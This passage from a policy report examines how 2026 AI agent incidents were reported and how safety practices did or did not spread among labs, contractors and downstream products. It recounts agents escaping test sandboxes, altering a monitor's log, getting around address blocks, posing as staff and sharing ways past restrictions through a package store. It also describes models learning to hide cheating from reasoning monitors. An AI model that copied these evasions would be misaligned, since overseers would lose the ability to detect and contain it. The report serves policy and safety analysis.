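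However, Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the lab's cybersecurity and national security. Cal OES could therefore send the report to CAISSI, whose staff would be better able to judge it and would know what to ask the lab. CAISSI couldn't compel the lab to answer either.

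The Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches such as failing to report, making false statements about catastrophic risk or breaking the lab's own safety framework. SB 53 sets no penalty for having an incident, which is sensible because a lab would otherwise be penalized for reporting honestly. But a lab that reports on time, and whose framework promised little, can carry on as before, and the state would have no power under SB 53 to make it repair the log.

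The Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI is the most forceful step any authority has taken over the year's agent incidents. The reporting system probably contributed little to it. California officials had already said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, so the state can't easily accuse OpenAI of failing to report it.

### Pressure from Washington

The Super Intelligence Force's 120-day mandate runs until 1 February 2027, and its recommendations may include mandatory incident reporting. Nobody appears to have announced a penalty for labs that don't report incidents in the meantime.

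The task force's leader, Jay Clayton, has given instructions anyway. MeriTalk reports him saying that after learning about the incomplete visa applications, the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. This was better than a fine, since the organisations got a promise of practical help. It is less clear what Clayton could have done if Anthropic had refused, or whether anyone has checked that the patches work.

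The federal government has at least one way to block access to a model. China Daily (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models for users in Europe and elsewhere, after the Commerce Department issued an order on national security grounds. The government can issue such an order without an incident report, and a lab can't easily predict which reports might lead to one. This may make some labs more careful, but others may put less in writing.

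An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency had also opened an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which case the break-in can't have prompted it. The FTC can compel labs to hand over documents, which could help it check their public claims about safeguards. For example, it could find out whether a lab that advertised a monitor with a 95% catch rate knew that the monitor covered only 60% of its workloads. No findings from the inquiry appear to be public.

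### CAISSI's money and independence

CAISSI has the federal government's specialist testers, but its budget of $10 million a year and lack of a permanent head leave it poorly equipped to help. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) recounts that a new director lost the job in April within days of getting it. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

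Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI reported informally to the White House, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. CAISI can't order a lab to do anything, so its findings matter only if someone powerful reads them, and a chief executive is more likely to return a call from the White House than one from a small technical office. A president who took an interest in the centre's work might also secure more money for it. OpenAI and others have asked policymakers to give it more funding and support.

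The arrangement could also make CAISSI more secretive. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. CAISSI stopped publishing before the reported request to its staff, so the arrangement can't fully explain why it stopped, but it gives staff another reason to keep their findings inside the government. If the White House gave CAISSI more money without letting it publish, federal officials would learn more about the models, but rival labs and customers would not.

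More money also wouldn't immediately give CAISSI a good test for agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Earlier methods measured only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent that completed its coding task after rewriting the monitor's log would pass such a test.

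### Does anyone tell the other labs?

A rival lab that heard about the rewritten log could quickly check whether its own agents had the same permission. But SB 53's reporting section doesn't require California to tell other labs, and they are not among the recipients to whom Cal OES may send a report.

The law requires only the anonymised annual summary, which goes to the Legislature and the Governor from 1 January 2027. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the report in the example arrived just after the first summary, almost a year could pass before the next one, where it might appear only as part of a total.

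Europe's position on publication is less certain. Feedback from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, on rules for the Scientific Panel includes wording that would make the panel's alerts public, without details identifying the model or its provider. The adopted rules, available on EUR-Lex, say the panel should carry out its tasks transparently, but they say so in a recital, which explains a law's purpose and creates no duty by itself. It is unconfirmed whether the binding articles require publication. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission, but its members have signed declarations of confidentiality.

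The Commission may have passed on a hint through its questions. Virkkunen said that in its first requests, it asked the most advanced developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. A lab that got this question would know to check its own environments, but it wouldn't learn how another lab's agents had escaped.

No authority appears to have told other labs what it learned from one lab's reported failure, although private warnings could have gone unnoticed. The federal practices of October come fairly close because they address the kinds of failure that had occurred that summer, but they give general advice and don't explain any particular case. UK AISI came closer when it published a report on its own agents, telling every lab what the agents had done and which set-up mistakes had let them do it. This was relatively easy to publish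 because the mistakes were AISI's own.

An authority that passes on a lab's full report could help attackers and make labs less candid, but it can avoid most of that risk by describing only the weakness. For example, "An agent altered the log its monitor reads; check whether yours can" would be enough for another lab to start looking. Rivals might guess which lab reported the problem, since there are so few frontier developers, but they wouldn't learn much about its systems.

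California could already try this with federal help. Cal OES could pass the report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which routinely publishes warnings about software flaws. CISA could then write the notice and send it to every lab. SB 53 allows Cal OES to share the report but doesn't require it to, and it doesn't require CISA to issue a notice.

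## How does one lab's practice spread to others, and where does it fail?

A lab that wants to know whether its agents can alter their monitor's log doesn't have to wait for a notice from CISA, because it may learn from other labs. Safety practices have spread between labs in four ways:

1. A lab imitates what a rival has published.
2. Labs share information through an industry body.
3. A contractor that works for several labs brings the same practice to all of them.
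4. A standard or law takes up one lab's practice and asks it of the others.

Labs can copy each other's practices quickly, but only the parts they can see. OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, but a lab that wanted to copy Anthropic's monitors would need details that Anthropic doesn't publish. An industry body can share such details, though only with its members. A contractor can run the same test for every client without any of them publishing anything. Law is usually the slowest route, but it is the only one that applies to labs that don't want to change.

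### What passes through the Frontier Model Forum

The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Neither xAI nor any Chinese lab is a member.

In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

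- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, hacking ability and the ability to act autonomously

The Forum's May 2026 issue brief adds nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, a member that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks can use it to test its own safeguards, but presumably not to win over the rival's customers.

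Outsiders know little about what members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared. Before the agreement, the Forum arranged briefings for members' researchers on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about misuse. In February 2026 the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The May brief claims that this led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe or count any. The full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

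In the clearest reported example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Frontier Model Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The source is *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a commentary that relays Bloomberg's reporting. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so there is a safety case for sharing these methods. But every lab also loses money when somebody copies its model, and labs share most easily when they all gain from it.

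The agent failures of 2026 fit the three categories less well. An agent that hacks its way out of a sandbox shows a capability of concern. But when a contractor leaves a test environment connected to the internet, the mistake is in the environment and is neither a flaw in the model nor a threat to it. A good training method also fits no category neatly, though the reference to safety protocols suggests that members read the agreement broadly.

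Antitrust law may be one reason the categories are narrow, since competition authorities are suspicious of rivals that exchange confidential information. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Meserole runs the Forum, so his request is good evidence that its members are cautious. It doesn't show that the law prevents them from sharing safety lessons, and the Forum says its arrangements already comply with antitrust rules.

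The May brief also argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, because broad reporting duties could overload regulators and discourage companies from sharing. But if near misses go mainly to the Forum, the public can't check whether anyone learns from them. The Forum could partly fix this without revealing secrets by publishing how many items members shared each year and how often a recipient changed something as a result.

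Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and define what labs' voluntary commitments mean in practice, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, as relayed by Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The founders hope to launch it by early 2027.

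*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerages regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a federal regulator. The labs wanted federal oversight for their body too, but the White House told them to reach an industry consensus first. Without federal oversight, the companies that make the commitments would also decide what counts as keeping them.

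### From one company's policy to law

The safety framework is the best example of a practice that spread. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which named dangerous levels of capability, tied each to safeguards and promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Within three years, rules on two continents included versions of the idea.

| Date | Step | What changed |
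|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | One company binds itself, with nobody outside to enforce it |
| December 2023 and May 2024 | Similar documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Each company picks its own thresholds |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit | Sixteen companies at first promise to publish frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds |
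| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | A regulator receives the framework, and signatories may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework and can face penalties for breaking it, but the law sets no level of danger at which they must stop |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | Laws in New York and Illinois | Two more states adopt similar duties |

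The order of events doesn't prove that OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied Anthropic. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the evaluators who later formed METR were promoting the same idea to several companies. Both probably influenced the two labs. Anthropic's policy showed rivals and officials that a company could write one and stay in business.

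A framework is a public document, so a rival can copy it without access to anyone's code, and writing one costs little compared with training a model. Frameworks also gave lawmakers something to require when they didn't know enough to specify safeguards themselves.

But companies copied the form much more faithfully than the content. Stelling and colleagues, whose median score for twelve frameworks was 18%, also compared the median with the best commitment that any company had made on each criterion:

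| Part of the framework | Best commitments combined | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis | 39% | 17% | 22 |

These gaps probably exist because the Seoul commitments asked companies to publish a framework, but nobody had the job of rejecting weak ones. Secrecy can't explain the gaps, because every commitment in the study is public. Technical differences explain them poorly, since the widest gap is in governance, where a company can copy a rival without any scientific advance. Only Anthropic gave any detail about a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies received no marks for internal audit.

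The laws partly fixed this problem by making companies' promises enforceable. They did less to determine what companies promise, and a company that promises more can now be sued on more grounds.

Some companies declined to sign all or part of the EU Code. Meta signed the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both companies, but Meta must show compliance another way, and the AI Office can't simply compare Meta's documents with those of the signatories. More legislation may follow. In November 2026 Congresswoman Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor for AI legislation, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

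### The pledge to pause

In February 2026 even Anthropic dropped the strictest part of its original policy, a promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

Some invented figures show how the argument works. Suppose that a lab values a pause at +10 if all three of its rivals also pause, and at −6 if any of them carries on. Each rival pauses with probability p, independently of the others, so the expected value of pausing is:

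10p³ − 6(1 − p³)

If the lab thinks each rival is 80% likely to pause, the result is about +2.2. At 60% it is about −2.5, and the lab breaks even at 72%. So a lab that cares just as much about safety as before can still change its mind about pausing because it trusts its rivals less. Outside checks that raised its confidence from 60% to 80% would make the pause worthwhile again.

On this account, labs adopted the same pledge but could not rely on one another to keep it. The Seoul signatories all promised not to develop models that were too dangerous, but each set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. A lab could not have told whether a rival was keeping the promise or had just set looser thresholds.

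Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because of competition, though a company would naturally rather blame its rivals than its own plans for growth. Stelling and colleagues provide some independent support for Anthropic's explanation. They found that several frameworks measure a company's risk relative to its competitors', and warned that this could let standards fall across the whole industry. The pledge was public, so secrecy played no part. Antitrust law can't explain why Anthropic dropped a promise it had made alone, but it may help explain why the labs didn't replace it with a joint one. An agreement among competitors to stop making something is much harder to defend under that law than an exchange of jailbreaks.

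Critics can fairly object that the pledge lapses when rivals are close, which is just when it matters. But if Anthropic had left in place a promise it no longer meant to keep, it would have misled everyone who relied on that promise.

Labs paused work in 2026 without any general pledge to do so. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and OpenAI put a major training run on hold in August. Each pause had a specific fault to fix and a foreseeable end, so a rival could gain only a few weeks. Such pauses seem to spread more easily than open-ended promises to stop. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. These mechanisms are useful, but having them doesn't commit anyone to use them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French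 safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth.

### One contractor and three labs

Irregular supplied the test environments in Anthropic's July incidents. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that the company also ran the environments behind disclosures by Meta and OpenAI. Google has disclosed an incident too, but it is unconfirmed whether Irregular was involved.

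In one test by the contractor Irregular, models were instructed to attack a fictional company. *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular's engineers had picked a name that happened to match a real domain. The models were supposed to find the target inside a simulated network, but the environment also had internet access, and models from several labs occasionally targeted the real company instead. In Anthropic's runs, this gave the model access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

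A shared contractor thus spread one mistake to several labs without any of them copying another. The warning spread through the same contractor. Anthropic warned Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular warned OpenAI on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026). No authority passed a warning between labs that quickly in any of the year's known cases.

Contractors are also well placed to notice rare faults, because they see every client's runs. Suppose that a fault shows up in one run in 20,000, and that three labs each do 10,000 runs (invented figures). The chance that a given lab's runs contain at least one failure is:

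1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ 39%

For the contractor, with all 30,000 runs, the figure is 78%. But someone has to recognise the failure. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. It also says the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so a monitor that flags attacks will flag nearly everything.

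The first step, noticing the problem, was the one that failed. Technical difficulty explains much of this, and commercial pressure may have contributed, since Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. But neither explains why nobody confirmed that the environment was sealed before the tests began, which is much easier than reading the logs afterwards. Anthropic and Irregular each apparently assumed that the set-up was what it expected, and nobody had clear responsibility for checking.

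A contractor can warn each client separately without the labs exchanging anything, so antitrust caution was hardly an obstacle. But client confidentiality slowed the public account. Irregular timed its post to follow its customers' disclosures, and security experts criticised the post for not giving the total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

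The post also leaves unclear why Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario when Anthropic says that its three incidents each involved a different one. The coincidence of names explains the first of Anthropic's incidents, but not the malicious Python package or the model that scanned about 9,000 targets. All three incidents depended on internet access that the environments shouldn't have had. Another client would want to know how many of Irregular's environments had that fault, and for how long.

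SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that evaluators record the exact configuration of every run, so that they can tell each client whether a newly discovered fault affected it. Contracts for AI tests usually cover a single engagement, so a client may otherwise have no way of learning months later that its runs used a faulty set-up. This information would matter a great deal to a lab that had already published the results in a system card.

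### A lesson that was already public

Irregular made its errors before the summer's disclosures, so we can't use them to judge whether anyone learned from those disclosures. A better case is a test the research company Trajectory Labs ran in October, after OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had all published accounts of agents attacking real systems during evaluations.

Trajectory Labs wanted to know whether agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon would break rules when they faced an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to ten problems that didn't exist, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and told them never to give up. The agents had access to Epoch's real website. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, this is what followed:

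- On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the site for administrators' credentials and private test records. Epoch noticed, set up a decoy and opened a hotline on which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees.
- Trajectory Labs found out by reading transcripts, told Epoch the next morning and moved the test to a local copy of the site.
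- On 23 October some agents realised that they were using a copy, found the real site's address and connected to it directly. Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses they had used, and an agent found another. When it blocked direct connections altogether, an agent fetched the site's public pages through an outside web-reading service.
- From 26 October Epoch agreed to further tests against its real site, which received more than 65,000 requests.

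Trajectory Labs admitted failings in its procedures, including experiments it ran without consent. It suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Epoch has not independently confirmed which model was involved.

The relevant lesson was public before the first attack on Epoch. AISI had published an account of its own incident, in which agents had also been given internet access deliberately, 77 days before the attack. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published 19 days before the attack, describes how the institute tightened internet access and began monitoring runs live. AISI hoped that others would find the account helpful. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published four days before the attack, lists ten practices, one of which is to verify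 and strengthen containment before resuming agents' activity. Trajectory Labs resumed with a barrier that its agents got past within three days.

Secrecy therefore explains very little here. Four days is too short to expect anyone to adopt new federal guidance, but 77 days is not. Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from reading a public report. Technical differences are a better excuse, since Irregular's environments had internet access by mistake and Trajectory Labs' agents had it on purpose. A lab that took "make sure the sandbox is sealed" as the whole lesson might think it irrelevant to a test that needed the web, but AISI's case was close to this one.

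The experiment's design suggests that half of the summer's lesson had reached Trajectory Labs. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake, and Trajectory Labs designed its experiment to study impossible tasks, but without the precaution that should have accompanied the finding.

Nobody had the job of making sure that evaluators acted on the reports. Trajectory Labs isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, no licence or accreditation was at stake, and anyone with API access could run the test without Google's approval. On 4 August OpenAI had promised to convene national institutes, independent evaluators and other labs within weeks to discuss safer testing, and Irregular had promised a white paper on good practice. It is unconfirmed whether either produced a standard, or whether Trajectory Labs took part in the discussions.

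The agents turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, where they swapped ways of getting past restrictions. OpenAI's agents had also built message boards, and in July they had escaped through a flaw in a service that supplied packages. Evaluators should therefore treat a package store as both an escape route and a way for agents to communicate. Trajectory Labs told Google about its results, but it is not known whether Google changed its safeguards, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*.

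### Reasoning that graders should not see

A third case, hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score it in training, is harder to judge because outsiders can't see whether a lab does it. A model graded on its reasoning might learn to write innocent reasoning while behaving just as badly.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. A few months later, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged developers to consider how their training choices affect whether a model's reasoning remains useful to monitor.

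Knowledge of the problem has therefore spread well, but it is much less clear how widely labs have adopted the practice of hiding reasoning from graders. OpenAI openly states the practice in the training guidelines it proposed to other labs in September 2026. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all follow it in every training run, and no outside evaluator appears to have verified it at any lab, including OpenAI.

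Some of the difficulty is technical. An agent may write notes to itself in a file or send messages to other agents, and a grader may need to read these to score the work. Labs could draw the line between reasoning and work in different places and all claim to follow the rule. A lab could also break the rule by accident if a bug copies the reasoning into the text a grader receives.

Competition gives labs reasons both for and against hiding a model's reasoning from the grader. A grader that reads the reasoning might catch more cheating in the short run and produce a model that scores better. But a lab also harms itself if showing the grader the reasoning makes its monitors stop working. Secrecy is probably the larger obstacle to knowing whether the practice spreads, since labs guard the details of how they reward their models. Antitrust caution can't be the main obstacle, because researchers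 from competing labs have published a paper together on the subject.

An evaluator inside a lab could check the rule with fairly little effort. It could give a grader two copies of the same completed task, identical except that the reasoning in one includes an admission of cheating. If the scores differ by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader is receiving reasoning that it shouldn't. The evaluator would have to repeat this for each kind of grader and confirm that the lab uses the same graders in its real training runs. METR's agreed work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run could include such a check, but the published terms don't specify one.

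### When labs should not copy each other

Despite these failures, labs shouldn't necessarily all adopt the same practices as soon as possible. A common rule can make a poor practice hard to change, particularly once labs have built systems around it and regulators have learned to inspect it. Irregular's case shows another danger. If the three labs had each built their own tests, they would probably not have attacked the same company.

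Variety can be valuable for monitors too. Suppose that three labs' monitors each miss 20% of new tricks. If all three use the same monitor, a trick that gets past one gets past them all, so the chance that nobody notices it is 20%. If they use different monitors that fail independently, it is:

0.2³ = 0.8%

However, labs benefit from having different safeguards only if they are good at warning each other about failures. When one lab catches the trick and stays silent, each of the other two still misses it 20% of the time.

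The dispute about internet access in tests shows where a uniform rule could go wrong. A ban on access would have prevented most of the incidents at Irregular, AISI and Trajectory Labs. But Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet, and a lab that tested its models only offline might release one that was more dangerous than it seemed. AISI resumed most of its evaluations with tighter controls, which seems better than a ban for now. A standard could require every evaluator to list what its agents can reach, prove before each run that they can reach nothing else, and watch the run live, while letting evaluators design their own test environments.

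A requirement can seem sensible but be too weak, and labs may stop looking for problems once they have met it. Irregular usually checked that its fictional companies didn't share a name with a real one. Requiring this check would have changed nothing, because the initial review missed the real domain. Irregular now recommends checking again before every run, since somebody may register the name after the test is written.

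## Which safeguards reach the products built on a model?

Sealing a test environment protects outsiders while a lab tests its model. It does nothing for the people who use the model afterwards, who get only the safeguards that reach the product. Suppose a software company builds an assistant for a hospital on a frontier model. The assistant summarises patient records, answers staff's questions and books appointments. The safeguards that might protect patients sit in four places:

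- in the model, which the lab has trained to refuse some requests and to stay within its task
- on the servers that run the model, where filters screen what goes in and comes out, and monitors look for misuse
- in the product, which limits what the assistant can open or change and which actions need a person's approval
- in the lab's organisation, which reviews a model before release and can withdraw it

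The software company could get the model in several ways, and the choice determines which of these safeguards come with it.

| Safeguard | Lab's own interface | Another company's cloud | After further training by a customer | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Yes | Yes, if it is the same model | Partly, and unpredictably | At first, but users can train it away |
| Lab's filters and monitors | Yes, unless the lab turns them off | Only those the cloud company runs | Possibly, if the lab still hosts the model | No |
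| Permissions and human approval | If the builder adds them | If the builder adds them | If the builder adds them | If the builder adds them |
| Lab's review and power to stop | Yes | Review yes; stopping may need the cloud company's help | Review covers only the original model | Review yes; no power to stop |

Trained behaviour is kept when a model is copied, and a cloud company normally runs a copy of the same model. Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, describes copying each model into accounts that Amazon controls. But trained behaviour varies between models. In UK AISI's July test, with the developers' filters off, most of the models stayed within bounds, but Mythos 5 repeatedly did not.

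Further training can change a model's behaviour in ways the customer didn't intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of coding examples with security flaws. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the new version gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and the original gave none. A hospital's training data would be far more benign, but the software company still couldn't assume that the lab's test results applied to its version.

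Filters work only on traffic that passes through them. Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in July if they had been switched on. On Bedrock, according to the same documentation, model makers can't see customers' prompts or the model's replies, so a lab can't monitor them for misuse. Amazon runs its own checks for abuse, and the software company would have to ask how they compare with the lab's. In the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI warns that developers may need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. OpenAI also acknowledges that attackers could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and that it could not then revoke access.

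Permissions depend on the builder in every column, and METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI showed that even a lab can get them wrong in its own products. The hospital would be safer if it enforced limits in its own records system, for instance by giving the assistant an account that can't delete anything.

A lab can stop a model it hosts, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it suspended two models for users in Europe and elsewhere. It is unconfirmed whether that suspension also reached copies on other companies' clouds. Under the EU Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a company that trains a model further and becomes the provider of the modified version has to document only its modification. The lab's documents and the company's could therefore both be accurate without either describing how the modified model behaves.

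Some invented figures show how much a missing safeguard can matter. Suppose that the model's training prevents 90% of harmful actions, the lab's filters stop 80% of the rest, and hospital staff catch 70% of what remains. Of 1,000 harmful actions, the number that get through is:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 6

Downloaded weights come without the lab's filters, so 30 get through. If further training has also cut the share the model itself stops from 90% to 60%, the number rises to 120. The example assumes the hospital's approval step works equally well in all three cases. In practice it would probably get worse, since staff with more to check tend to check less carefully.

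### What the lab must tell the software company

In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 53* requires a lab to give companies that integrate its model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the licence, the size and format of inputs, the tools needed for integration and some information about the training data.

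The minimum does not include safeguards' error rates, or notice of incidents or changes to the lab's filters. The general duty to explain limitations might cover some of this, since it is hard to understand a model's limitations without knowing, for example, how often it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a referral letter. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so a lab could argue that such figures are confidential.

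Labs that sign the Code's transparency chapter also promise to publish a contact for requests, keep their documentation up to date and store old versions for ten years. If a builder needs further information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the lab promises to provide it within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. If the assistant suddenly started refusing to discuss opioid doses with nurses, the software company could ask whether the lab had tightened a filter, and should know within two weeks. But if the lab had loosened the filter, nothing would seem wrong on the ward, so the company would have no reason to ask.

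The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* objected that an early draft of the code kept several items from companies building on a model, including information on data management and energy use. A company selling to hospitals would probably need notices about filters more than those items.

The right to information also covers only the software company. The hospital is not a downstream provider unless it builds the assistant itself, so it can't demand the documents or file a formal complaint about the lab. The software company must keep the documents confidential, which may limit what it can pass on. Labs that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to give builders this documentation unless the model is in the Act's most capable category. A hospital product built on a smaller open model could therefore come without the developer's filters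 or the documentation that Article 53 otherwise requires.

### Who notices a failure first

Suppose the lab updates the model to a version that is more persistent in completing tasks. A nurse asks for an urgent appointment on a fully booked day, and the assistant makes room by cancelling another patient's. That patient would probably be the first to find out, on arriving at the hospital. Staff might well blame a clerical error.

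The records that could explain the cancellation are in different places. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a December commentary by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, while the customer holds the logs of the systems the agent acted on. For the hospital assistant, the division might look like this:

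| Who | What its records show | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Which account cancelled the appointment, and when | Why, and whether the lab had changed the model |
| Software company | The nurse's request and the assistant's actions | The lab's filters, and failures in other companies' products |
| Lab, if it hosts the model | The model's reasoning and any filter's decision | That a patient turned up and had no appointment |

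Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, found the same difficulties across the industry. They drew on 87 papers and on workshops that the US testing centre held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The obstacles they list include logs scattered across companies' infrastructure and too little sharing of information about incidents and model components. They also treat who should do the monitoring as an open question.

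Neither a hospital nor the lab whose model it uses is well placed to spot a rare fault alone. If an assistant built on the model wrongly cancels an appointment once in every 20,000 bookings, a hospital with 100 bookings a day would see this about once in 200 days. A lab whose model serves 300 such hospitals would handle three wrong cancellations every two days, which is enough to reveal a pattern, but they would look much like correct ones to the lab. Hospitals can recognise the errors, so they and the lab would have to share information to find the pattern.

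If the lab discovers the fault, the hospital depends on the lab to tell it, and by then the hospital's logs may no longer exist. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs, and reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. A victim that kept logs for 90 days would have lost those from the breach about a month before Google confirmed it. Australian officials first saw OpenAI's email 84 days after the Medicare breach, so with 90-day retention they would have had six days to find the relevant logs.

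### What the NIST workshop found

Even when the right logs exist, it is often unclear who has to hand them over. At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere discussed such problems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November.

According to ExecutiveGov, participants noted that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may each control some of the technical records and some of the ability to fix a fault. How an organisation buys AI can also limit what information it can get during an incident. For example, a hospital that bought its assistant through a reseller might have no contact at the lab.

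Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to provide evidence, along with clear lines of communication between all the companies involved. The hospital would have to consider the whole chain when writing these terms. Suppose that the lab, the cloud company, the software company and the reseller each promise to notify their own customer within 72 hours of learning of an incident. If each takes the full 72 hours, the hospital hears 12 days after the lab does. A clause requiring the lab to notify everyone at the same time would cut this to three days, but the lab may not know which hospitals use its model.

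Keeping evidence is especially difficult for a hospital because the assistant's prompts contain patients' medical histories. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of an agent's actions for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The hospital could store the full text and give the lab only the time and reference number of each request. That should be enough for the lab to find its own records, if it has kept them.

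Workshop participants also discussed stopping an agent by revoking its permissions and credentials, since disconnecting one computer may not be enough when the agent can reach several connected services. A hospital can revoke that access without a vendor's help if it knows which accounts the assistant uses.

These findings are the views of the people who attended the workshop, and neither summary of the report gives the number of existing contracts that lack the terms they wanted. The workshop also took place two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. NIST intends to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibilities, but NIST's plan sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

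### The organisations that agents affect

The federal practices published in October don't fill this gap. TechRadar's commentary criticizes them for addressing labs, when none of the victims it lists was training or testing an agent at the time. It counts roughly 30 incidents that four labs disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

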